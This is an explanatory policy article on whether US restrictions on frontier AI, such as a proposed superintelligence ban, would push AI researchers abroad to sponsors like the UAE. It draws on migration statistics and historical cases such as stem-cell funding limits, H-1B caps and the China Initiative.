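# AI researchers moving abroad under restrictive policy: the UAE, other sponsor states and the risks to national security

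## What is the worry about AI researchers moving abroad?

The worry is that if a country restricted advanced AI, its leading researchers would take their work elsewhere. This is narrower than the ordinary movement of AI researchers between countries for pay, visas, colleagues or access to chips. It concerns frontier researchers, the small number of people with first-hand experience of designing or training frontier models (AI models that are among the most capable at a given time). Many of them work for a handful of companies in the United States. An often-mentioned destination is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of monarchies on the Persian Gulf with oil money, a growing stock of AI chips and a poor human-rights record.

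In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that could make it a crime to build AI systems that can themselves do AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so by their account the ban would cover systems now in use. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison. The bill is not law, but suppose it passed and a researcher who builds such systems at a Californian company then got an offer from Abu Dhabi,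 the Emirati capital, with a good salary and plenty of chips.

A different group of people has already received a similar offer. In the spring of 2025 the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team of about 30, resigned together after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency encroached on their work. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reports that an Emirati brigadier general read about the resignations in the press and asked a Pentagon liaison office for the director's contact details. He proposed that the whole team move to Abu Dhabi to set up an AI service for the UAE's defence ministry, which he said would invest a trillion dollars in AI over ten years. Two of the staff met him in a Washington hotel, and one recalled the pitch as "You can do whatever you want; we just want you over here." None of the former staff who spoke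 to the reporter wanted to go. One did not want to work for a foreign government without democratic values, though he knew of colleagues who were considering it. These were not frontier researchers and no law had banned their work, so the case is little help in estimating how many people a ban would move. But it does show that recruiters can act quickly, since the general made his approach within about a month of the news.

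### Five links

Between a bill in Congress and any harm from a laboratory in Abu Dhabi lie five steps, and the worry needs all of them.

1. **A restriction comes into force.** Most bills die, and a law that passes may exempt much of the work.
2. **Researchers leave because of it.** They could also change subject, or wait for the law to change. Some who leave would have left anyway.
3. **They choose a risky sponsor over a friendly democracy.** Someone who can no longer do the work in California might go to London or Toronto.
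4. **They can do comparable work there.** This depends on chips, colleagues, data and money, and on how much of the old work a person can reproduce from memory.
5. **Harm to the home country or the world follows.** A new laboratory might build something dangerous or leak it to a rival. It might also build an unremarkable chatbot.

A *sponsor*, in the third link, is a state or state-controlled body that pays for a researcher's work and can direct its use. The UAE's main AI company, G42, fits this definition because its controlling shareholder is the country's national security adviser, a brother of the ruler. The power to direct the work matters as much as the money. Zero Day recounts how, about a decade before the general's visit, the Emirati firm DarkMatter hired former US National Security Agency staff who thought they would be defending networks. They ended up building spy tools, and the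 work later extended to hacking dissidents and journalists.

Since every link has to hold, the whole chain can be no more likely than its least likely link, and it will usually be much less likely. The figures that follow are invented to show the structure. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of harm would be 0.7 to the power of five, or about 17 per cent. But that calculation treats the researchers as one person, and a law binds many people. Suppose a ban covers 300 frontier researchers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of joining a risky sponsor. The chance that nobody goes is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, and the most likely outcome is that two or three go. So the second and third links can be unlikely to hold for any given person and still hold for somebody, and much of the risk then depends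 on what two or three people could do when they arrived.

### What the restriction forbids

"Restricting AI" can mean several things, and they push different people.

A rule may limit **what anyone may build**. The Sanders–Casar bill does this twice over: it would ban superintelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and it would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process running. Such a law binds citizens and foreigners alike, and the only way to go on doing the work legally is to do it somewhere else. Where that could be is less obvious than it sounds. Britain has a bill to ban superintelligence too, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), so the friendly democracy in the third link might have closed the same door. The American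 bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects anywhere in the world. (An export control is a law requiring government permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners.)

Vague rules may also push people out. Semafor's *A radical idea to make the UAE an AI innovation hub* describes how American regulators applied old laws to cryptocurrency case by case, without clear guidelines, and many companies left the country in response. Dubai and Abu Dhabi welcomed the industry and became hubs for it.

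Other rules limit **who may do the work**. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what it would take to protect American AI companies from spying by a rival superpower. It says that at most of these companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. It argues that removing them all would drive the talent abroad. Such a rule would leave the work legal and the laboratory open but exclude particular people, many of whom have a home country that would be glad to have them back. Visa trouble is a milder form of this exclusion. In a survey the paper cites, 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

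A government can also restrict **how a company deals with the state**. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argued with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models, and faced the threat of losing all defence contracts. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cites the dispute as a sign of how frontier companies might come to want to emigrate. Unlike a ban on experiments or the loss of a visa, this pressure falls on the employer, and affects researchers only if the company shrinks, changes course or tries to leave the country.

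### What a person, a team or a company can take along

To build a frontier model, a laboratory needs large amounts of *compute*, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. That was enough to fill one 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

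Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the connections between neurons in a brain. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards without the developer's permission. Hendrycks and colleagues count both weights and research ideas as the core information to protect.

Researchers who move abroad also take *tacit knowledge* with them. This is know-how gained from experience that is not recorded in papers or code, so customs officers cannot find it in a search. For example, an engineer who has worked on several large training runs may recognise early that one is going wrong, or know which published methods stop working at scale.

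A single researcher who emigrates lawfully takes tacit knowledge and remembered ideas, but leaves the model weights and chips behind. A team also takes its members' experience of dividing the work. That seems to be why the Emirati general asked for the entire Pentagon group: he wanted people who already knew defence work to build his new service from scratch. Teams also start companies. In the comments on the forum copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, one commenter pointed to Mistral, a French developer founded and largely staffed by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind, and noted that Washington either supports such firms hiring from American laboratories or does not object to it. The reply conceded that staff can probably move abroad, but held that they cannot take their employer's intellectual property with them.

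To move abroad, an AI company would have to transfer its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, and Redwood Research argues that the US government could stop this. Companies have nonetheless used the threat of relocating to bargain against regulation. Much of the public argument about AI "leaving" fails to distinguish between engineers emigrating and companies relocating, which are very different things to prevent.

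### Why two or three people could matter

The companies' hiring is some evidence that they think a few researchers are exceptionally valuable. A dozen people involved in recruitment told Reuters that the contest for "superstar researchers" had reached the level of professional sport (carried in Gulf Today as *Recruitment of AI researchers grabs attention in US*, 2025). High pay shows what an employer expects from a researcher in a well-equipped American laboratory, but it is weaker evidence of what the same person could do in a new one.

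In the Boston Consulting Group study *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025) judge that even a modest fall, by American standards, in the flow of AI talent into the United States could significantly help other countries that hope to supply AI to the world, including some Gulf states.

The UAE may now find it harder to get skilled people than permission to buy chips. On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips there, putting the country in the same category as long-standing NATO allies. Just Security still describes G42 as short of talent and capacity compared with the big American firms, and cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI talent was educated there. The rest has to come from abroad, and much of it does. Jassem's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete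 for skilled workers* (2026) reports that the UAE ranked second in the world for net AI talent migration, meaning arrivals minus departures. That ranking counts all AI professionals, very few of whom have trained a frontier model.

### Who raises the worry, and what they want done

Some critics oppose a national pause or ban on AI because they think a pause would push researchers to places with looser rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, focused instead on competition with China in its criticism of the Sanders-Casar bill. It argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage, since China would carry on, and would do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

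Some supporters of a ban use similar reasoning but reach a different conclusion. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, opposes banning data centres because American companies could build them in the UAE or China. It proposes prohibiting superintelligence itself instead.

For security officials and analysts, the worry starts with the country researchers move to. In late 2023 US intelligence officials warned of ties between G42 and the Chinese government and its intelligence services; G42 later said it would withdraw all its investments from Chinese companies. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, advises realism about the Emirati interest in hedging between the United States and China. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* warns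 that advanced AI technology in the Gulf will attract Chinese and Russian efforts to obtain it, whatever the hosts intend. These warnings are mostly about chips and software, but anyone who extends them to researchers will tend to want tighter control over who leaves and what they may do afterwards.

Supporters of open immigration want nearly the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear leaks, but they recommend easier and more reliable visas for AI scientists, because a researcher who can settle in the United States has less reason to work for anyone else.

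The main doubters dispute the fourth link. Redwood Research accepts that individual researchers could move abroad, but thinks they probably couldn't compete with the companies they left using only what they know. On that view, a government worried about displacement (restricted work moving to a country that permits it) should watch the chips and the model weights, and need not do much about the people.

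Different parts of the US government have taken different positions on this. In 2024 the chair of the House committee on competition with China called for export licences on sales to G42. A year later a Pentagon office helped an Emirati general reach engineers who were leaving the department, and in 2026 the Commerce Department lifted the chip restrictions.

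## Where do AI researchers move, and what does the UAE offer them?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks the UAE second in the world for net AI talent migration. The ranking uses LinkedIn data on each country's net gain in 2025 per 10,000 of its LinkedIn members. Luxembourg came first with 5.23, the UAE second with 4.40 and Australia third with 1.79. Saudi Arabia had 1.77 and the United States 1.22.

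The National described the measure as movement relative to the size of each country's workforce, which is slightly inaccurate because the denominator counts only people with LinkedIn profiles. This probably makes the UAE look better, since construction workers and housekeepers make up much of its workforce and few of them have profiles.

Dividing by membership also lets a small country score high with few arrivals. The rates in the table below are Stanford HAI's, but the memberships are round numbers assumed for illustration.

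| Country | Net AI migration per 10,000 members, 2025 | Assumed LinkedIn members | Net arrivals this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 500,000 | about 260 |
| UAE | 4.40 | 8 million | about 3,500 |
| United States | 1.22 | 240 million | about 29,000 |

On these assumptions, Luxembourg ranks first in the world with a gain of about 260 people. The United States ranks much lower, although it gains more than a hundred times as many. The UAE gains about an eighth as many as the United States.

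The number of AI workers in the UAE matters less than the kind of work they do. LinkedIn defines AI talent mostly by the skills people list and the jobs they hold, so its count includes consultants who sell chatbots to banks. About 0.7 per cent of its members in the UAE qualified in 2025, or some 56,000 people if it had 8 million members there. A stricter count in the same Stanford HAI index found 3,090 AI authors and inventors in the UAE, against 220,520 in the United States. That count used data from Zeki, a firm that identifies people outside China by what they have produced, such as research, datasets and new models.

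Perhaps one in eighteen AI professionals in the UAE has done publicly visible research. If new arrivals resemble the people already there, a net inflow of 3,500 would include only about 200 researchers of any kind. This estimate is rough and depends on an assumed membership, but that assumption would have to be very wrong for the ranking to be useful evidence about frontier researchers.

Some of the index's numbers are also hard to reconcile. A second chart of the LinkedIn measure, covering 2021 to 2025, appears to end at 6.52 for the UAE instead of 4.40, and at 7.76 for Luxembourg, though the UAE comes second either way. ThePrint, citing the index, reports a net outflow of AI talent of 7.1 for Canada in 2025 and 2.4 for Germany, without explaining the units, while LinkedIn's measure shows both countries gaining people. This is probably because one dataset covers researchers and the other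 covers the wider workforce, which can grow even as researchers leave.

A net figure also doesn't show how many people arrive and leave. A gain of 3,500 could mean 4,000 arrivals and 500 departures, or 20,000 arrivals and 16,500 departures. The second is plausible because many foreigners in the UAE stay for a contract or two and then leave.

The share of Emirati LinkedIn members with AI skills rose 121 per cent between 2019 and 2025. This was the fastest rise of any country in Stanford HAI's sample, though it started from a low base.

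### Graduates of every subject

The UAE ranks fourth in the world as a destination for mobile graduates, according to another LinkedIn figure. In *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026) used LinkedIn's tool for advertisers, which estimates how many members fit a given description, to look for people who had attended one of 1,504 universities in the QS world rankings and had changed country between two jobs. The United States had 38.4 per cent of them, Britain 7.9, Canada 6.8 and the UAE 5.2. Singapore had 4.0 per cent and Saudi Arabia 3.0.

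These people had studied subjects ranging from law to marketing, and they usually found work in the new country through business development or operations roles. The figures are therefore some evidence of whether educated foreigners find the UAE a tolerable place to work, but they don't measure anything specific to AI. The tool also returns no result for groups smaller than 300, so it would miss a dozen frontier researchers moving to Abu Dhabi together.

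Prama and colleagues list Indonesia (16.7 per cent) and Brunei (6.0 per cent) among the top 20 destinations for people leaving the United States. Brunei has fewer than half a million inhabitants, so it is hard to believe that it attracts so many of America's departing graduates, and the method may be wrong about other small countries too. The broad ordering, with the United States far ahead of every other country, is probably right.

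### Did Chinese researchers leave the United States?

Authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, are a closer match for the researchers whose moves abroad cause concern. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries.

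During those years, the US government delayed visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether, and prosecutors indicted a series of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. Then the pandemic closed the borders. Even so, 87 out of 100 stayed, which suggests that pressure alone leads fewer people to leave than one might guess. This is weak evidence about the effect of a ban, because nobody had forbidden them to do their research. The sample is also small, and ten leavers out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent.

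Of the ten who left, two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's best universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing as an undergraduate, wrote widely cited papers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and started Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are good enough that many American start-ups now build on them. A country that retains 87 per cent of its immigrant researchers can still lose a lot if even one in a hundred leaves and founds a company like Moonshot.

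### What "30 to 1" means

Press reports in October 2026 used a different number. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, compared 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025 with one who "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that one researcher as moving from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude that 30 researchers move from China to the United States each year for every one who moves the other way.

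Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. For every 30 people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, one person with an American first degree works in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. Both ratios count people by where they work now, and they may have moved last year or twenty years ago.

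Part of the 30-to-1 ratio reflects how many researchers China educates. In the 2025 sample, 57 per cent of authors had a Chinese first degree and 13 per cent an American one, so the ratio would have been 4.4 to 1 if both groups had been equally likely to move to the other country. After adjusting for this difference, a researcher educated in China is about seven times as likely to be working in the United States as a researcher educated in the United States is to be working in China.

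The 30 to 1 ratio also excludes everyone who returns home. Someone who, like Yang Zhilin, earned a first degree in China and a doctorate in America, then went back to China to work, is counted on neither side. American officials worry about this move most when they talk about losing people to China, but the ratio doesn't show whether such returns are rising or falling.

The study's net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" is evidently the number of people in the sample who worked there minus the number who took their first degrees there, not a year's arrivals. Thirty-four per cent of the sample worked in the United States and 13 per cent had American first degrees. The difference is 21 per cent of a little over 10,000 people, or about 2,100.

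A country can keep a large number of AI researchers long after fewer new ones start arriving. IANS reports the caveat that many of the researchers in the sample decided to come to America years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

The Carnegie Endowment's retention rates are more useful than the ratio for assessing American concerns. Of the authors with an American first degree, 89 per cent worked in the United States, the highest rate in the study. The rate was 77 per cent for South Korea and 60 per cent for Europe.

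All of these studies depend on people publishing, so they will miss a frontier researcher who has published nothing for three years. Staff at the big AI companies publish fewer prominent papers than they used to. Stanford HAI counted industry contributions to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but to six of those of 2024.

### Whom does China attract?

China has made a serious effort to recruit abroad. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, The Straits Times reports, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. A state programme called Qiming places senior researchers in Chinese technology companies. It typically asks applicants for a doctorate and work experience abroad, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent.

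Few of the people who take up these offers seem to be foreigners. China has done much better at keeping its own graduates. The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. That share includes people who went abroad and came back, but a booming home industry and tighter American visas have both given graduates more reason to stay. By 2025, 41 per cent of the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample worked in China, compared with 34 per cent in the United States.

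Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and found that more than half had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States went home, and how long they had stayed there did not meaningfully predict whether they would.

Some frontier researchers do return to China, though. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In the same article, Matt Sheehan estimates that researchers from China do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He doubts that spies among them could steal anything as valuable as that work.

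The UAE has to offer foreign researchers good terms because it educates too few AI researchers to staff a strong laboratory without them. A country that educates thousands of NeurIPS authors can build such a laboratory almost entirely from people who never moved abroad.

### What Abu Dhabi offers

Academics can move to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the UAE government founded in 2019 as a graduate school solely for AI. Its graduate students receive full scholarships, so professors get funded students without spending months on grant applications, and their colleagues all work in the same field.

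The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory founded in 2020, is closer to an industrial research centre. It employs full-time researchers in AI, cryptography, robotics and several other fields, and built the Falcon series of openly available models. G42 hires engineers for commercial AI and data centres. The UAE's armed forces also recruit, and have sought to recruit software engineers leaving the Pentagon.

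MGX is an investment fund that G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, set up in 2024. It mostly needs financiers, but it could fund a departing researcher's start-up. It has also invested in American developers, including OpenAI, so Abu Dhabi already has a financial interest in frontier AI work without researchers having to move there.

The ruling family backs all of these seemingly separate employers, and the national security adviser who controls G42 also chairs MGX. A researcher who fell out with one employer might have trouble getting hired by another in Abu Dhabi.

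The UAE has no personal income tax, so a British or Indian researcher who gives up tax residence at home pays no tax on their salary. US citizens and green card holders gain much less, because the United States taxes them wherever they live. It exempts roughly the first $130,000 of foreign earnings, so an American earning $1 million in Abu Dhabi would still owe US tax on about $870,000. Many of the researchers whose moves raise national security concerns are US citizens or green card holders.

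Emirati employers publish little about what they pay senior researchers, so it is hard to say whether they could match the American companies. They would have to make up for lost shares as well as salary. Staff at a frontier company usually receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. If the company has grown tenfold in value since a researcher joined, the shares given up may be worth more than several years of tax-free pay in the UAE.

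Residence is probably a stronger selling point. An ordinary Emirati work visa depends on the job, but the "golden visa", which is open to scientists and other specialists, lasts ten years, is renewable, covers the family and needs no employer sponsor. Since 2021 the government has also been able to offer citizenship to selected scientists, though it rarely does. An Indian researcher in California might face a wait of many years, possibly decades, for an American green card. Ten secure years in Abu Dhabi, a few hours' flight from home, could well appeal to that person more than to an American-born colleague.

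Some researchers can work for an Emirati sponsor without moving. In 2025 MBZUAI launched an Institute of Foundation Models with sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, so an engineer in California can join it without appearing in migration statistics. If Congress banned the work, the ban would also apply to the Silicon Valley site, and staff there would have to stop or transfer to Paris or Abu Dhabi. Transferring would be easier than most moves abroad because they would already have a job and know their colleagues.

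### How the other destinations compare

The UAE's position differs greatly across the three counts. The first two columns of figures in the table are from Stanford HAI, and the last is from Prama and colleagues.

| Country | Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Share of mobile graduates, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 4.40 | 3,090 | 5.2% |
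| Saudi Arabia | 1.77 | 3,430 | 3.0% |
| Singapore | 1.36 | 6,610 | 4.0% |
| Canada | 1.23 | 31,450 | 6.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.04 | 34,370 | 7.9% |
| United States | 1.22 | 220,520 | 38.4% |

Saudi Arabia's offer is similar to the UAE's, with untaxed salaries, a wealthy research university, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), and a state-owned AI company, Humain. It has slightly more AI authors and inventors than the UAE but three times the population, and its net inflow is well under half the UAE's.

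Singapore has more than twice as many AI authors and inventors as the UAE, with a little over half the population. The Carnegie Endowment found that Singapore's two main universities ranked 13th and 16th in the world for NeurIPS authors in 2025, up from 25th and 29th in 2022. Unlike the UAE, Singapore taxes salaries, though lightly by European standards.

Most researchers like to work near other good researchers, and Britain and Canada each have about ten times as many AI authors and inventors as the UAE. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a frontier researcher there could change jobs without leaving the city, and Britain's Global Talent visa lets a recognised researcher come without a job offer. Canada has publicly backed AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Unlike the UAE, neither democracy can offer untaxed salaries or a ruler who can quickly approve a new laboratory.

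### Who has gone to the Gulf?

The best-known recruits are senior academics. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became president of MBZUAI in 2021. That year Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks dates to the early 1990s, left Switzerland to direct the AI initiative at KAUST. Such appointments help a university attract younger staff, but neither man came from a company that builds frontier models.

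Cases of senior researchers leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for a job in the Gulf are hard to find. Some moves may not have been announced, particularly those by less senior researchers or into work for the state, and the statistics are too coarse to reveal them. But hiring a famous researcher would be good publicity, which Abu Dhabi readily seeks, so people would probably have heard if it had hired several well-known frontier researchers.

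Researchers have also moved in the other direction. Several people who worked on TII's early Falcon models left to found Adaptive ML, a start-up with offices in Paris and New York. They took with them the experience of training large models that they had gained at Emirati expense.

Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent shows that a frontier researcher will sometimes leave the United States for a country with a very different government, but Yao was also returning home to China. Hardly any frontier researchers grew up in the UAE, so it can attract them only with the work, the money and the visa.

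## Did earlier restrictions on science make researchers leave?

No country has yet banned frontier AI research, so the evidence on how researchers respond to restrictions comes from other fields. Since 2001 the United States has withheld money from one kind of research, turned away foreign workers, investigated scientists with ties to China, and cut research budgets across the board. Some people left each time, though usually far fewer than had said they might.

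### Stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other funding, but most basic biomedical research at American universities depended on federal money. Bush had said more than 60 lines were eligible, but five years later only 21 had approval.

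The best-known departure was that of Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001, before the policy was introduced. He gave political uncertainty about his research as a main reason. In 2006 the cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore, complaining of tight budgets and the political climate at home. They moved back to the United States, to Houston, a few years later.

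*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) surveyed 1,033 stem-cell scientists and 3,751 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields to find out whether such people were typical. About 35 per cent of the stem-cell scientists and 27 per cent of the others replied. Among heads of laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent in the other fields.

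That difference could just mean that stem cells were fashionable and the people who worked on them had plenty of options. Levine therefore compared states that restricted embryo research with states that supported it. Stem-cell scientists in restrictive states rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than their field and state alone would predict. After that adjustment, working on stem cells made no clear difference by itself.

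In *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), Levine also counted job offers. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had an offer from abroad in the previous year, according to the extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). This figure doesn't show how many moved. The stem-cell laboratory heads were also more likely to be foreign-born (35 per cent, against 20 per cent of the comparison group), which would by itself bring them more foreign offers. About 34 per cent of all the stem-cell scientists' offers were for jobs in California, against 11 per cent in other fields, which is a better clue to what happened next. Californian voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004.

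The addresses on published papers give a better idea of where researchers went. Moves abroad by those working on human embryonic stem cells rose briefly in 2003, by an amount that could be chance, and then fell back. Among those who moved to a new city, the share choosing California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006. Many who might have left the country seem to have moved to a state that would fund them instead.

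American output also stayed high. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that 34 per cent of the world's papers in the field from 1999 to 2010 had US-based authors, compared with 29 per cent of other stem-cell papers. The US share might have been higher still without the policy, which some economists estimate reduced American output in the field by 35 to 40 per cent in the early years.

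Some of the work moved abroad while the scientists stayed. Almost 30 per cent of the American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and Vakili and colleagues found that these partners were disproportionately in countries with permissive rules. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) examined the creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted. It concluded that American researchers used their partners' looser rules to do this work, though the sample had only 37 such papers.

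Singapore may be the closest parallel to the UAE in this episode, because it was small, rich and permissive, and it recruited foreign scientists. It produced 4 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1 per cent of those on other stem cells. In a later article, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010), Levine found that China appealed to American biomedical researchers across fields, mostly those of Chinese descent, while Singapore appealed to stem-cell scientists in particular. So a small state can attract people by permitting what others restrict, even if they have no family ties there.

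### Visa caps and jobs abroad

The H-1B visa lets American companies hire skilled foreigners, often graduates of American universities. In 2004 the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and companies that relied on the visas could no longer get enough.

In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) matched visa applications to confidential government data on the foreign offices of 2,263 American multinationals. The companies most dependent on H-1B workers increased employment at their existing foreign offices by 27 per cent more than companies that didn't use the visas.

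Heavy users of H-1B visas might have been expanding abroad anyway, so Glennon also used a natural experiment. In 2007 and 2008, so many companies applied at once that the government allocated the visas by lottery. Companies won about half of their applications on average, but the share varied by chance. Those that fell further short of the number of visas they wanted expanded more abroad, and other differences between the companies are unlikely to explain this.

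For each visa refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad. The most international companies hired 0.9, presumably because they already had offices, managers and lawyers in the right places. The hiring was concentrated in India, China and Canada, and research jobs moved most. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Microsoft, which moved work to Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters near Seattle.

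This is the strongest causal evidence of the four, but its data cover jobs, not the people who filled them. A new job in Vancouver could have gone to an engineer who failed to get a US visa or to a Canadian who had never applied for one. Glennon told Quartz, in *H-1B restrictions are pushing companies to offshore jobs*, that the hire in Canada was probably "the exact same person". In India and China, the hire could easily have been someone else.

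These workers also stayed with an American employer. If an AI company moved a refused researcher from San Francisco to its Toronto office, the United States would lose a taxpayer and someone for researchers nearby to learn from, but no foreign state would control the work. That would be a much milder outcome than the researcher joining a sponsor such as G42.

### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, but it often pursued academics of Chinese origin for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was arrested in January 2021, and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later. The department stopped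 using the programme's name in early 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tracked scientists with Chinese surnames through the addresses on their papers. It counted scientists as having left if their first paper had an American address and later ones had only foreign addresses. According to the version published in 2023, as reported in *Reverse Brain Drain?* by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 19,955 scientists left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621, and the rate was 75 per cent higher after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

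How much of this did the Initiative cause? Departures had been climbing for years, as Chinese universities offered better posts and bigger budgets. The 2022 version lists moves to China year by year, and adding up its fields gives these totals:

| Year | Moves to China | Growth over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 490 | |
| 2015 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 40% |

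In percentage terms, moves to China grew slightly more slowly after 2018 than before. The trend speeds up in Xie and colleagues' analysis because they measured each year against a fixed baseline from 2005 to 2010, and steady percentage growth gets steeper every year on such a chart. Still, growth might have been expected to collapse while China's borders were nearly shut for much of 2020 and 2021, and fear of prosecution may have helped to sustain it. The Initiative probably pushed some people out, but it can't explain all of the 75 per cent.

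The method also relies on surnames, which don't show whether someone is an immigrant from Beijing or a third-generation Californian. Papers appear months or years after the work, so some scientists counted as leaving in 2019 had decided to leave before the Initiative existed.

Xie and colleagues also analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022. Sixty-one per cent had thought about leaving the United States, and 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group set up in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations. Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm, because frightened people were more likely to reply.

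The same paper describes the number who had gone back to China as "very small" relative to the whole population of Chinese-American scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang traced AI researchers over much the same period and similarly found that 87 in 100 stayed. But a government can lose much of the work of researchers who stay. In the survey, 45 per cent of the scientists who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of parallel investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that scientists with past Chinese collaborations published less in the life sciences afterwards.

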